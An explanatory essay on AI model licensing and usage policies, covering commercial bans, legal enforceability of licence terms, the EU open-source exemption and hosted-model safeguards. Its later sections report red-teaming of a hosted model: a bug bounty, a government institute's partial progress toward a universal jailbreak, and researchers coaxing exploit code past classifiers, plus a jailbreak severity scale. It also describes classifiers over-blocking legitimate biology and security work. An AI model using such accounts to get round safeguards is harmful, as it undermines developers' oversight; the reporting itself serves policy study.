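Most people use AI through finished products, and a commercial ban can keep a model out of them. Under FLUX's free licence, for example, a law-abiding company could not build an app that lets teenagers put a classmate's face into any picture, even if it gave the app away. The ban therefore restrains established companies and any careless deployers who read the terms. It may also hinder wrongdoers who lack the skill to run a model themselves, but they can still look for an app whose maker ignores licences or uses a model with MIT or Apache terms. If models with those terms are nearly as good, the ban mostly changes which model the app uses.

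A commercial ban is also easier to police than a list of forbidden uses, because companies have to advertise what they sell. A developer that finds its model in a rival's product can demand payment or threaten to sue. That is a serious threat to a well-funded company but a weaker one to a three-person firm. A fraudster who uses the model for a scam also breaks the ban, but he will ignore it as he would any other licence term. A state agency can use the model in secret without selling anything.

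A large customer that wants to make money from a model has to approach the developer, who can then demand more than a promise. Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2026) require paying customers to filter what the model produces, or review it for unlawful content before distributing it, and let the company require particular filters. Customers must report how many images they generate, or install software that does so. They may not pass the model on or offer it through an API. They must delete every copy when the licence ends, and the company can also order them to delete a model it has withdrawn.

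The reporting duty gives Black Forest Labs some of the visibility that developers normally lose when they hand over weights, but the company can learn little from a count of images about what they depict. Its free licence already requires filters or review, so the main safety gain is that the company knows who its customers are and has a contract to enforce. Cloudflare, which hosts FLUX.2 [dev] as a partner, advertises zero data retention for the model in *flux-2-dev*, meaning that it does not store requests and answers. This protects customers' privacy but leaves less evidence if somebody misuses the model.

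Size thresholds bring the wrong companies into these contracts if the aim is to prevent accidents. Llama's limit covers only a few of the largest technology companies, which have lawyers and safety staff. Stability's limit exempts firms with less than $1 million in revenue, the group most likely to include careless deployers. An anonymous wrongdoer will not apply for a contract, and a state or a rich criminal group can pay the fee through a front company.

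Finally, a research-only period could give people time to study a model before it spreads. This helps only if outsiders find something important while the developer can still act on it. LLaMA's approved researchers had about a week's head start over everyone else, far too little for serious study. For FLUX.2 [dev], Black Forest Labs only asks people to share contact details and accept the licence before they download the model. The software company Unsloth explains in *FLUX.2 dev* that it has republished the unmodified weights so that people can skip this step. The licence terms still apply to that copy, but Black Forest Labs no longer learns who has downloaded it.

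### Harm without profit

Many serious misuses involve no sale, so a rule against profit does not describe what is wrong with them. A man who makes fake nude pictures of his former girlfriend and sends them to her colleagues wants to humiliate her and earns nothing. A volunteer who fills a local Facebook group with invented stories about migrants may be spending his own money. An intelligence service that uses a language model to sort stolen e-mails is funded by taxes.

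Under Stability's definition, the first two could correctly call their use non-commercial. The FLUX definition would catch some of these people, but only incidentally, because it excludes personal use connected with "employment responsibilities". A salaried propagandist would probably break it, but an unpaid one would not. A separate list in the licence forbids non-consensual intimate images, defamation, military use and surveillance. If Black Forest Labs deleted the commercial ban and kept that list, the former boyfriend would still be in breach and would be no easier to find.

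The argument for a commercial ban is stronger when harm grows as a business grows. An app maker who earns money from every fake nude has a reason to find more customers, improve the pictures and make the app easy enough for anyone to use. A licence that denied the app maker a good model, or gave the model's owner a way to close the business, could prevent more harm than action against individual users. However, such a business already ignores more serious rules, and the people behind it may be hard to identify. A commercial ban works best on an ordinary company whose product is lawful but risky, such as a companion chatbot for lonely teenagers or a cheap tool for screening tenants.

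### Safety motives and business motives

Meta gave a safety reason for LLaMA's non-commercial terms and a financial one for the 700-million-user limit in Llama 2. MBI Deep Dives' *Meta 2Q'23 Earnings Update* records Zuckerberg telling investors in July 2023 that if Microsoft, Amazon or Google were going to resell Llama through their cloud services, Meta should get "some portion of the revenue", though he did not expect much money from it soon. The licence also forbade using Llama 2 to improve other large language models (Fortune, 2023). Both terms limited what competitors could gain from Meta's work and had little to do with misuse, since the companies above the user limit were among those best able to monitor their customers.

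Stability AI's reasons were similar. In *Incorrect statement on website related to Stability AI Community License*, a critic quoted a passage from the company's website listing the principles behind its community licence. These include freedom for artists, support for research and clear terms, but not preventing misuse. The critic objected that Stability called them "open source principles" while charging companies with more than $1 million in revenue, which open-source licences do not allow.

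Black Forest Labs seems to have mixed motives for its licence restrictions. Its free licence requires measures against unlawful content, which the company had no obvious commercial need to demand of hobbyists. The licence also forbids using FLUX's images to train a competing model. But the company sells permission for commercial use at its discretion, which suggests that the ban on such use mainly protects its income.

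Meta changed its terms several times in 2026. It first kept its new Muse Spark model closed, a break with the Llama years that *Life After Llama* describes. In July it renamed its Llama API and removed the 700-million-user restriction from the API's terms, according to ConductAtlas' *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026). In August it released Muse Glimmer, a smaller model with 30 billion weights, under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone sell products built on it, including large companies (Hugging Face, 2026).

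Zuckerberg presented the August release as a way to stop a few companies or governments from controlling advanced AI. Chan (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* that he also defended distillation, on the principle "that you can learn from anything you can observe". That principle is hard to reconcile with the clause that had barred developers from using Llama 2 to improve other models. Fortune (2026) also pointed to more ordinary motives, since Meta's recent models had fallen behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic and the company needed to reassure investors.

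Then in October Meta published the weights of a much larger model, with 816 billion parameters, under a new licence. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free". The stronger model thus has commercial limits that the weaker one lacks. Meta based its case for safety on extra training and on tests against its own risk thresholds, and presented the licence only as a matter of who could use the model for free. Somebody could still defend the limits on safety grounds, since a more capable model can do more damage.

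The two image companies changed their licensing less. Black Forest Labs released the *FLUX.2* [klein] family in January 2026 with non-commercial terms for the 9-billion-parameter version, and Stability still had its $1 million limit in the summer.

### Costs to small firms and researchers

The price of a commercial licence can determine whether a small firm uses a model. Licences for FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], an image-editing model, started at $999 a month at release, according to The Decoder's *Black Forest Labs opens its AI image model FLUX.1 context [dev]*. That is about $12,000 a year, which an advertising agency might easily afford but a freelance illustrator could not. Stability's revenue limit suits freelancers better but has odd effects. A garden centre with $1.2 million in sales needs a paid licence to make a poster, while a start-up with $20 million from investors and no revenue can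 use the model free.

Small firms also have less protection if the developer changes its mind. OpenRAIL-M grants its copyright licence irrevocably, but Black Forest Labs can end the free FLUX licence at any time by giving notice, and any breach ends it automatically. A company could lose the right to continue after months of testing the model. Paying customers also face some risk, because they must delete a model when told to.

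The FLUX licence permits research, but it also forbids anyone to "circumvent or remove any security or protection" or to enable functions disabled in the model. A safety researcher who fine-tunes the model to test how easily its safeguards can be removed is doing what the licence forbids. The licence has no exception for such tests, so a cautious university might refuse to approve them. Independent auditors face a further risk, because a fee for testing the model could count as payment arising from its use.

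Restrictions on access also make published results harder to check. A second laboratory needs the same weights to repeat an experiment exactly, and under LLaMA's original terms it had to apply to Meta and wait. Meta looked for applicants affiliated with an institution, so a retired engineer or an independent researcher had little chance of approval. The company could in effect choose who checked work on its model, even if it never used that power to keep critics out.

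The FLUX licence restricts researchers less in this respect. Anyone who accepts it may download the model, and a laboratory may share its fine-tuned version for non-commercial purposes if it includes the licence and states that it changed the model. Even a company can repeat the experiment outside production. But if Black Forest Labs withdraws the licence, a researcher must stop using the weights, so she can no longer lawfully rerun her own published experiments.

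## Whether model licences can be enforced

To enforce a licence, a developer has to notice the breach, identify the user, establish a legal right, choose a court and obtain a remedy. Even if the developer wins, other people may have copied the model in the meantime.

Suppose a company sells business portraits made with an image model whose free licence forbids commercial use, and a man runs the same model at home to make nude pictures of a woman from his office, which he posts under a false name. The licence forbids both uses, but the developer has a much better chance of stopping the company.

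### Noticing the breach and finding the user

The portrait company has to advertise, so the developer may come across its website. Outsiders may also work out which model a product uses. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* reports that an independent developer found the connection in Cursor's API responses within hours. A Cursor co-founder admitted that the company should have disclosed it, and Moonshot called the arrangement an authorised partnership.

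When someone generates pictures with a model on a home computer, the developer can learn of them only if they surface, and even then may not be able to tell which model made them. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of ways to mark and trace models, warns that without these methods developers have no meaningful recourse against infringement.

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, argue that developers now need more help monitoring licences than writing them. They put their licence generator online in March 2024, with 10 mandatory and 15 optional restrictions. By May 2025 people had used it to create 308 licences, not counting obvious tests. But the team found tools for tracking whether users obeyed such licences "severely lacking".

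Open-source projects rely on automated code scanning, manual review and public reports to find licence violations. A scanner can find a model's name in published code, but it may not reveal whether a chatbot built on the model gives medical advice. McDuff and colleagues therefore suggest wider use of public forums where people can report suspected violations. This would particularly help universities and small organisations, which lack the resources to monitor for misuse themselves.

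They also point to fingerprints and watermarks. A developer can fingerprint a language model by training it to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt, then send that prompt to a service it suspects of running the model. A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output. If the nude pictures carried one, it could show which model made them but not who ran it, since everyone downloaded the same file. The man might also remove the watermark by altering the model or the pictures.

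Neither method works on output that stays on a private computer. If the man never shares the pictures, the developer has nothing to test, and the same is true if a firm secretly uses a model to rank job applicants. Software that reported every use would reveal these cases, but anyone with the weights can run them with different software. Such software would also remove the privacy that makes open-weight models useful to hospitals. McDuff and colleagues expect that, without good tracking, some developers may instead try to make their models perform badly at forbidden tasks.

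Once the developer has noticed the breach, it can usually identify the portrait company from public records. To find the man, it would probably need a court order for the website to disclose his account details, and those details might lead only to a disposable e-mail address.

### Whether anyone owns the weights

Copyright may not protect model weights. If it did, it would be the developer's most useful right, because it applies even to people who never agreed to a licence. Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, set out the doubts under US law in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), which the *Indiana Law Journal* published in 2025.

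US copyright requires a human author, but an automated process sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers it contains. The developer chooses the training data and method but not the individual values. The US Copyright Office takes a similar view of AI-generated pictures, comparing a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, so a court could deny protection to weights if it regarded them as purely functional.

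Henderson and Lemley point out that model weights have no human-written original, unlike the ones and zeros of ordinary software, which come from code that a programmer wrote. They accept that some people will see a parallel between the two, since copyright protects software's ones and zeros even though hardly anyone can read them.

A developer could try to claim rights in another part of the package. The code that runs the model is probably protected, but users can replace it. A carefully chosen collection of training data might qualify for copyright, but developers gather most of their data automatically, and the United States has no separate right in databases. The European Union has one, so a European court might reach a different result. However, Henderson and Lemley cite scholars with similar doubts about European law.

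A developer could even train a model to memorise a text it owns, then argue that the weights contain a copy. That argument would support the authors and newspapers who are suing AI companies for copying their work. The consequences could be especially serious for open-weight developers. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that if weights legally contain copies of the works used in training, a company presumably makes new copies of those works each time it distributes the weights.

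These are arguments about what courts would probably decide. As of August 2026, Chae and colleagues still found no settled precedent on whether copyright protects model weights, though they thought such protection unlikely.

### Conditions and promises in Jacobsen v. Katzer

A US case about software for model trains shows why copyright matters so much in enforcing free licences. Robert Jacobsen managed an open-source project whose program, DecoderPro, let hobbyists program the chips in their trains. Matthew Katzer's company sold a competing program that contained some of the project's files but left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and the description of changes that the project's licence required.

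Jacobsen asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the conduct before a full trial. The trial court refused because it thought Katzer had at most broken a contract. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the United States Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit overturned that decision. The licence let people copy and modify the software "provided that" they followed its terms, and the judges held that this wording made the permission conditional.

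A licensee who breaks a condition loses permission to copy and can therefore infringe copyright, while one who breaks a separate promise, which lawyers call a covenant, keeps that permission and is liable only for breach of contract. The usual remedy for breach of contract is money to cover the loss, and a developer who gives software away may struggle to show a loss. Both sides in the case admitted that contract damages might be impossible to calculate. Copyright gave Jacobsen a better chance of getting a court order to make the company stop.

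The appeals court did not grant him the injunction but sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether he met the other requirements for one. It also noted doubts about the old rule that courts could presume irreparable harm from copyright infringement, so even a developer with a valid copyright cannot count on an injunction.

Model developers can copy the "provided that" wording, but it may not work for every restriction. Henderson and Lemley cite a later ruling that breaching a condition counts as infringement only if the condition is connected to the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy. A duty to keep copyright notices on copies is obviously connected to those rights, but the connection is weaker for a ban on nude pictures, which concerns how somebody uses the model. If nobody owns copyright in the weights, people do not need the developer's permission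 to copy them, so withdrawing that permission would have no effect.

### Who has agreed to the licence

A developer without copyright can still sue for breach of contract, but only against someone who agreed to the terms. In US courts, a clear notice and a click are usually enough to show agreement, and the official download pages for Llama and Stable Diffusion require a click. If the portrait company downloaded its model from such a page, it probably entered into a contract.

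The company might instead have found a copy uploaded without the licence. It could then argue that it never agreed to the terms, and so could the man at home. If the uploader ignored a clause requiring him to pass the terms on, the developer may have a contract claim only against him. Henderson and Lemley add that courts dislike restrictions that follow goods from one owner to the next. The exceptions usually involve terms attached to a particular object or piece of software, and a developer may have no such property right in the weights.

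Other laws offer little help. Even if the man removed a filter that blocked nude pictures, this would probably not count as hacking under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that people do not break that law merely by misusing something they are allowed to access, and the man already has the whole model on his computer.

### Choosing a court

Even a valid contract can be unenforceable because of preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. State law governs contracts, and federal law governs copyright. A court may therefore dismiss a contract claim that asserts essentially the same right as a copyright claim, even when copyright does not protect the material. Otherwise companies could use contracts to control material that Congress had left free for everyone to use.

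US appeals courts disagree about when this happens, so it matters where the developer sues. Chicago would suit the developer because the federal appeals court there enforced a licence that forbade commercial use of a database in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), on facts close to the portrait company's. The court held that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright.

New York would be riskier. In 2022 the appeals court there rejected a claim by Genius, a song lyrics website, that Google had breached its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that it was using a contract claim to control copying, which is a matter for copyright law. William Alsup, a federal judge in California, went further in 2024 when he rejected claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that had collected and sold public posts, because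 X's terms would have created a private copyright system.

Henderson and Lemley think bans on training competing models are the least likely to survive these arguments. They are less certain about non-commercial terms. A ban on commercial use can work like a promise to pay, which courts often enforce, but the ban also restricts copying and can exclude competitors. Specific safety rules have better prospects because they concern harm to other people. The developer may therefore have a stronger legal argument against the man at home than against the portrait company, although the company is easier to find.

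If the user lives abroad, the developer also needs a judgment that courts there will enforce. Meta would have faced this difficulty if it had sued the Chinese military researchers who adapted Llama.

### Remedies and surviving copies

If the developer wins against the portrait company, the court can award money and perhaps order the company to stop using the model. Most companies would probably settle earlier by buying a commercial licence or switching to another model. But if the company had published a fine-tuned version of the model, the judgment would not erase the copies that other people had already downloaded.

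The developer might win an order requiring the man to delete the model and the pictures from his computer, but he could download the model again in an hour, and the pictures might already be on other websites. The developer would also struggle to put a figure on its loss, because the woman suffered the harm. Her own lawsuit or a criminal prosecution, where the law allows one, would address that harm directly without depending on the licence.

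Public authorities can also act without relying on a licence. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney used California's law against unfair business practices to sue the operators of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. Henderson and Lemley note that, by contrast, no developer of such models had sued the people misusing them.

Licences sometimes change what companies do without a lawsuit. InsightFace offers its face-swapping model, InSwapper_128, free only for non-commercial academic research, according to its web page *Enterprise Face & Person AI*. RunDiffusion, which rents out computers for making AI images, stopped installing the model for its customers, citing the restrictions on commercial use. Customers can still upload the file themselves, and RunDiffusion explains how. The change has reduced RunDiffusion's legal risk, but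 it delays a customer who wants to swap a face into a nude picture by only a few minutes.

### Few disputes have reached court

In December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce a model's responsible-use terms. Developers had suspended accounts. Meta had also sent copyright notices over the leaked LLaMA model, but gave up on them as copies spread and people began to contest the notices. The notices asserted a copyright in the model's weights that no court had confirmed.

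The disputes reported since then have mostly been conducted through public statements. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* reports that no lawsuit had followed Cursor's undisclosed use of Kimi by March 2026. That month the Japanese company Rakuten drew public criticism when it launched a model built on DeepSeek V3 after deleting the MIT licence file. Both disputes concerned credit and notices, which outsiders can check far more easily than harmful use.

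A US lawsuit over data comes closer to testing a restriction on AI use. In November 2025 the legal publisher Fastcase sued Alexi, which makes AI tools for legal research. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) describes Fastcase's claim that Alexi used a licensed database to train and run a competing commercial product. Alexi denied any breach. Fastcase had a signed agreement with a company it knew, but a model developer rarely has one with someone who downloads its model.

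Henderson and Lemley suggest that AI companies avoid suing users who break their terms partly because they fear what a court might decide. Cost alone does not explain their reluctance, since the largest companies can easily afford lawyers. Many train models on material from other people's websites, sometimes against those websites' terms. A ruling that such terms are binding could harm these companies more than stopping a few users would help them, while a loss would show every user that the restrictions were weak.

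### Replies to the "mirage" argument

Henderson and Lemley conclude that developers and governments should not rely much on these terms. They prefer that legislatures ban harmful uses directly, because laws are open to public debate, while companies write their terms alone. They also worry that researchers will obey restrictions that have no effect on criminals. Neither Llama 3.2's terms nor the FLUX licence exempts researchers who remove safeguards to test them.

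A licence term can affect behaviour even if a court might not enforce it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) predicts that the threat of legal liability will deter some people. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that companies may comply to avoid a costly lawsuit, and cite research showing that people feel bound by unenforceable contracts.

McDuff and colleagues are more hopeful. They agree that courts have not tested the restrictions, but think standard wording and better tracking would make licences more useful. Standard wording may help with companies like the portrait firm, but it would not help a court identify the man at home or give the developer copyright in the weights.

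Legislation could give licence terms some of the legal force they lack. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to put hidden labels in AI-generated content and to make licensees preserve them. If a developer learns that a licensee has disabled the labels, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Because the duty to stop comes from the statute as well as the contract, some of the objections to private terms may not apply to it. Henderson and Lemley still expect little compliance from users of open-weight models, who can keep running their copies after the developer revokes the licence.

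### Open-source status and the European exemption

Developers also have reasons to drop restrictions even if a court would enforce them. A licence that bans a field of use, as OpenRAIL-M bans medical advice, doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. Non-commercial licences also fail because they exclude business altogether, and Llama's licence fails because its limit of 700 million users treats the largest companies differently from everyone else. These restrictions fail the definition whether they are meant to prevent harm or to earn money.

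McDuff and colleagues trace this conflict to the four freedoms of the free software movement: to run a program for any purpose, study it, share it and distribute modified versions. Supporters value the first freedom partly because they do not want each author deciding which purposes are good.

The Open Source Initiative's separate definition of open-source AI requires developers to release the code and, where possible, the training data, in addition to using a permissive licence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) therefore distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, and notes that Llama usually does not count as open source because its licence is restrictive and its training code is missing. A model under an MIT licence can also fail to meet the definition if its developer keeps the training code secret.

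The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task. The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some of these duties, including keeping technical documentation for regulators and giving information to companies that build on the model. These providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models.

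The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain which licences qualify. People must be free to access, use, modify and redistribute the model. Non-commercial and research-only terms fail this test, as do limits based on the number of users. The provider also must not charge for the model. Dual licensing, in which some users get the model free and others pay, counts as charging, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

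The Commission is more lenient about safety restrictions in licences. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a licence can still qualify as open source if it contains specific, safety-oriented terms that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A model with such a licence can therefore count as open source under the AI Act without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition.

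| Licence terms | Meet the Open Source Definition? | Fit the EU exemption? |
|---|---|---|
| MIT or Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A few specific bans on dangerous uses | No | Probably |
| A long, general list such as OpenRAIL-M's | No | Uncertain |
| Non-commercial or research-only use | No | No |
| Free use below a revenue or user limit | No | No |

OpenRAIL-M is hard to classify because its restrictions vary widely. A ban on exploiting children is clearly about safety, but a ban on all medical advice, even under a doctor's supervision, may be unreasonably broad. A developer who wants the exemption therefore has a reason to shorten the list of restrictions or choose an MIT licence.

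The incentive to remove a commercial ban is strongest for a developer whose model is too small to pose systemic risk and who earns nothing from commercial licences. That developer would lose little and avoid some paperwork. Black Forest Labs, which sells such licences, would have to weigh the reduced paperwork against the lost licence income. The largest developers gain nothing from the exemption if their models pose systemic risk, however permissive the licence.

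The exemption depends on what the licence permits, whether or not users obey it. A developer can therefore keep the exemption without monitoring its ban on dangerous uses, but can lose it by including a commercial ban that no court would enforce. A developer that drops the commercial ban also loses contact with the companies that would have asked for permission.

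## Use rules for models that developers host

A developer that hosts its model can enforce its rules by refusing requests, without going to court or relying on copyright. But it first has to recognise which requests are harmful, and many of them look like ordinary work.

### One request, from sign-in to suspension

Suppose a freelance programmer maintains a dental clinic's booking website. She finds a flaw in the login page, and the clinic asks her to show that the flaw is dangerous. She asks Claude Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, to write an exploit, which is a program that breaks in through the flaw.

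The first check is on the user's account. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* excludes people in countries the company does not serve and prohibits banned users from returning under another account. If Anthropic recognises a banned user, it can refuse service before they enter a prompt.

A classifier then examines her request and should flag it because she asked for a working exploit. A less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over from Fable 5, and she sees a notice of the switch. If she had asked only for help repairing the login page, Fable 5 would probably have answered. Anthropic has also trained Fable 5 to decline dangerous tasks, and the classifiers check its responses as well as users' requests.

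Anthropic normally stores each request and answer for 30 days. Automated systems search these records for patterns that a single request would not reveal. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a sophisticated attacker can divide a job among many sessions and accounts. One account might ask how a clinic's software stores passwords, and another might ask how to copy a large file unnoticed. If Anthropic suspects a breach of its policy, it may warn the user, slow down or limit their access, or suspend or close their account.

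The programmer has broken no rule, since the policy allows security testing with the permission of the system's owner. But the classifier cannot tell whether the clinic gave permission, so it blocks her request as it would an attacker's. Anthropic acknowledges that a block does not by itself indicate a violation, and it lets professionals apply for looser safeguards.

Enforcement is harder when a user reaches Claude through another company's product. Anthropic's usage policy covers these users, but Anthropic may see only the company's account, and closing that account would cut off all of the company's customers.

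OpenAI uses similar layers. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a model trained to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as those to steal passwords, and classifiers that monitor for suspicious activity. Users whom OpenAI has vetted for security work must still follow its usage policies, and they still may not create malware or test systems without authorisation.

### Bans, conditions and borders

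Anthropic's current policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas. The table compares it with OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 and Google's generative AI policy of December 2024.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of flat bans | Weapons development, malware, predictive policing | Weapons development, malicious hacking, sexual violence | Phishing, malware, non-consensual intimate images |
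| Allowed under conditions | Advice and decisions in 11 areas, with expert review and disclosure | Tailored legal or medical advice with a licensed professional involved; high-stakes decisions with human review | Automated decisions that harm people's rights, with human supervision |
| Room for exceptions | Tailored contracts for some governments | National security work that OpenAI has approved | Educational, scientific or artistic uses, or a large public benefit |
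| Limits by place | Supported countries and a test of ownership | Supported countries | Supported countries |

All three forbid fraud and the sexual exploitation of children, but they differ more in how they treat risky but legitimate work. OpenRAIL-M banned medical advice even under a pharmacist's supervision. Anthropic's policy allows a pharmacy app to answer a customer's question about her tablets if a qualified person reviews the answer before she gets it and the app tells her that AI helped produce it.

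Anthropic attaches the same two conditions to decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs, school admissions and public benefits. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation and remains responsible for it. Some favourable decisions need no review, so an insurer may let Claude approve a claim in full without review, but not reject one. When Claude controls equipment that could hurt someone, a qualified person must be able to stop it at any time, and the limits on its speed or force must not depend on the model.

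These conditions have become broader. In 2025 Anthropic applied its high-risk requirements only to output that reached consumers. They now cover anyone who uses Claude for a recommendation in one of the listed areas, including businesses that serve other businesses, such as a recruitment firm that ranks candidates for an employer.

Hosting a model does little to help a developer enforce conditions of this kind. Anthropic may have the ranking of candidates on its servers, but it can't tell from that whether a recruiter read the ranking carefully or clicked "approve" 200 times in ten minutes. It has to rely on the customer's promise, much as it would under a licence for downloaded weights.

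Limits by country are easier to apply, at least roughly, because the developer can check a user's IP address, phone number and billing address. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China and other unsupported countries in July 2024. But a limit based on location does not cover a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, which has a Singaporean address and bank account.

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies controlled from countries where it does not offer its products, wherever those companies operate. The rule includes any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in such a country. For example, a games studio in Singapore with a 60 per cent owner in Shenzhen would lose access. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or work with the intelligence services, and that such companies could use its models to help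 the Chinese military or to train competing models through distillation.

The rule is based on what a government could make a customer do. This is a reasonable concern about a cloud-computing subsidiary with state contracts, but the rule applies equally to a studio that wants help writing dialogue for a game. Compliance is also hard to check, because an internet address doesn't identify a customer's shareholders, and a chain of holding companies can hide the real owner even from a bank.

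### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A company that hosts a model can offer it with different safeguards to different people. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched one model under two names. It offered Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run important infrastructure. In April, Anthropic had restricted an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to such organisations because it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a public release.

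Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation. Flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic considered this better for users than a refusal. A student whose innocent question about viruses was flagged would still get a competent answer. An attacker would also get an answer, but only from the weaker model.

In a later post, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block all work on ransomware, other malware and sabotage, which is far more useful to attackers than to defenders. They also blocked exploits and penetration tests, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. These tasks can be legitimate, but Anthropic lacked a good enough way to tell who was requesting them. It intended to allow many lower-risk tasks, such as finding flaws that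 other models could already find, and nearly all routine ones, such as debugging.

The boundaries were deliberately cautious. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers still block. A wider margin blocks more disguised attacks but also more legitimate requests from programmers. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

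The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. This figure counts both correct and mistaken blocks, so it is not the classifiers' error rate. It also averages over all users, most of whom had no reason to mention viruses or exploits. A microbiologist might see a fallback in almost every session, even if people who used Fable 5 to plan lessons or write contracts never saw one.

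### How well the safeguards held

Before Fable 5 launched, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on it in a bug bounty, which pays people for finding faults. They did not produce a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful abilities. Another partner made single requests for help with cyberattacks, both plainly worded and disguised with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial session.

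The institute's partial success deserves at least as much weight as the bounty. A thousand hours is about six months' work for one person, and a state intelligence service could assign a team for longer. Anthropic thinks completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible. It aims to make them so slow and expensive that it can detect an attacker before the damage spreads.

Amazon researchers soon found a smaller weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 and other weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It nevertheless trained a new classifier while access to both models was suspended from 12 June because of a US export directive. The classifier blocked the technique in over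 99 per cent of cases, but when Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

Anthropic's response to Amazon's finding shows why developers need a way to compare jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic drafted a scale from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere, works for many kinds of attack, takes little effort to use and is easy to find. If it adds nothing to existing tools, it scores 0 regardless of the other criteria. A jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, would have scored high just before the flaw became public in December 2021, but would score 0 today because ordinary scanners detect the flaw. By this standard, a restriction on a hosted model loses much of its value once a freely downloadable model can do the same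 work.

At first Anthropic also did not tell users when their requests triggered one of its safeguards, which covered requests about developing advanced language models. In a statement reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take longer to build because users can probe them for weaknesses, and that it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly. It then called hiding the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and promised a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. Researchers who don't know that a safeguard was triggered may blame a poor answer on the model or on their own experiment.

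Outside checks on later versions have been mixed. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that Anthropic left the UK institute out of pre-release testing for the first time. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that two other organisations tested the new cybersecurity safeguards, along with automated tests by the security company Gray Swan, and that Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. However, Anthropic chose and commissioned these testers, while the institute answers to a government.

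### Blocked work, and what Fable 5.2 does now

The June launch of Fable 5 disadvantaged biologists most. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) admits that the company released the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It argues that the alternative was to keep the model from everyone for weeks or months while the company refined the classifier. The early release was clearly better than a delay for lawyers and programmers, but biologists had to use a weaker model.

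The classifier's task is hard because beneficial and harmful research can begin the same way. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect people from. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on snake venom, whose toxic components make blood pressure collapse. A drug company or a poisoner could ask how to isolate those components, and the chemistry would be the same.

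In August Anthropic rewrote the rules that the biology classifier learns from, listing harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. People could now ask Fable 5 about their symptoms or blood tests, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. But requests about virology, toxicology and molecule design still went to another model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology and drug development.

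Anthropic relaxed the cybersecurity rules in September with the next version, Fable 5.1. Programmers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, could expect about 60 per cent fewer interventions per session, partly because Anthropic now let the public model look for software flaws. The classifiers still redirected requests for exploits, penetration tests and searches for flaws in compiled programs, whose original code the user may not have. The programmer at the dental clinic could therefore ask Fable 5.1 to find the hole in the login page but not to break in through it.

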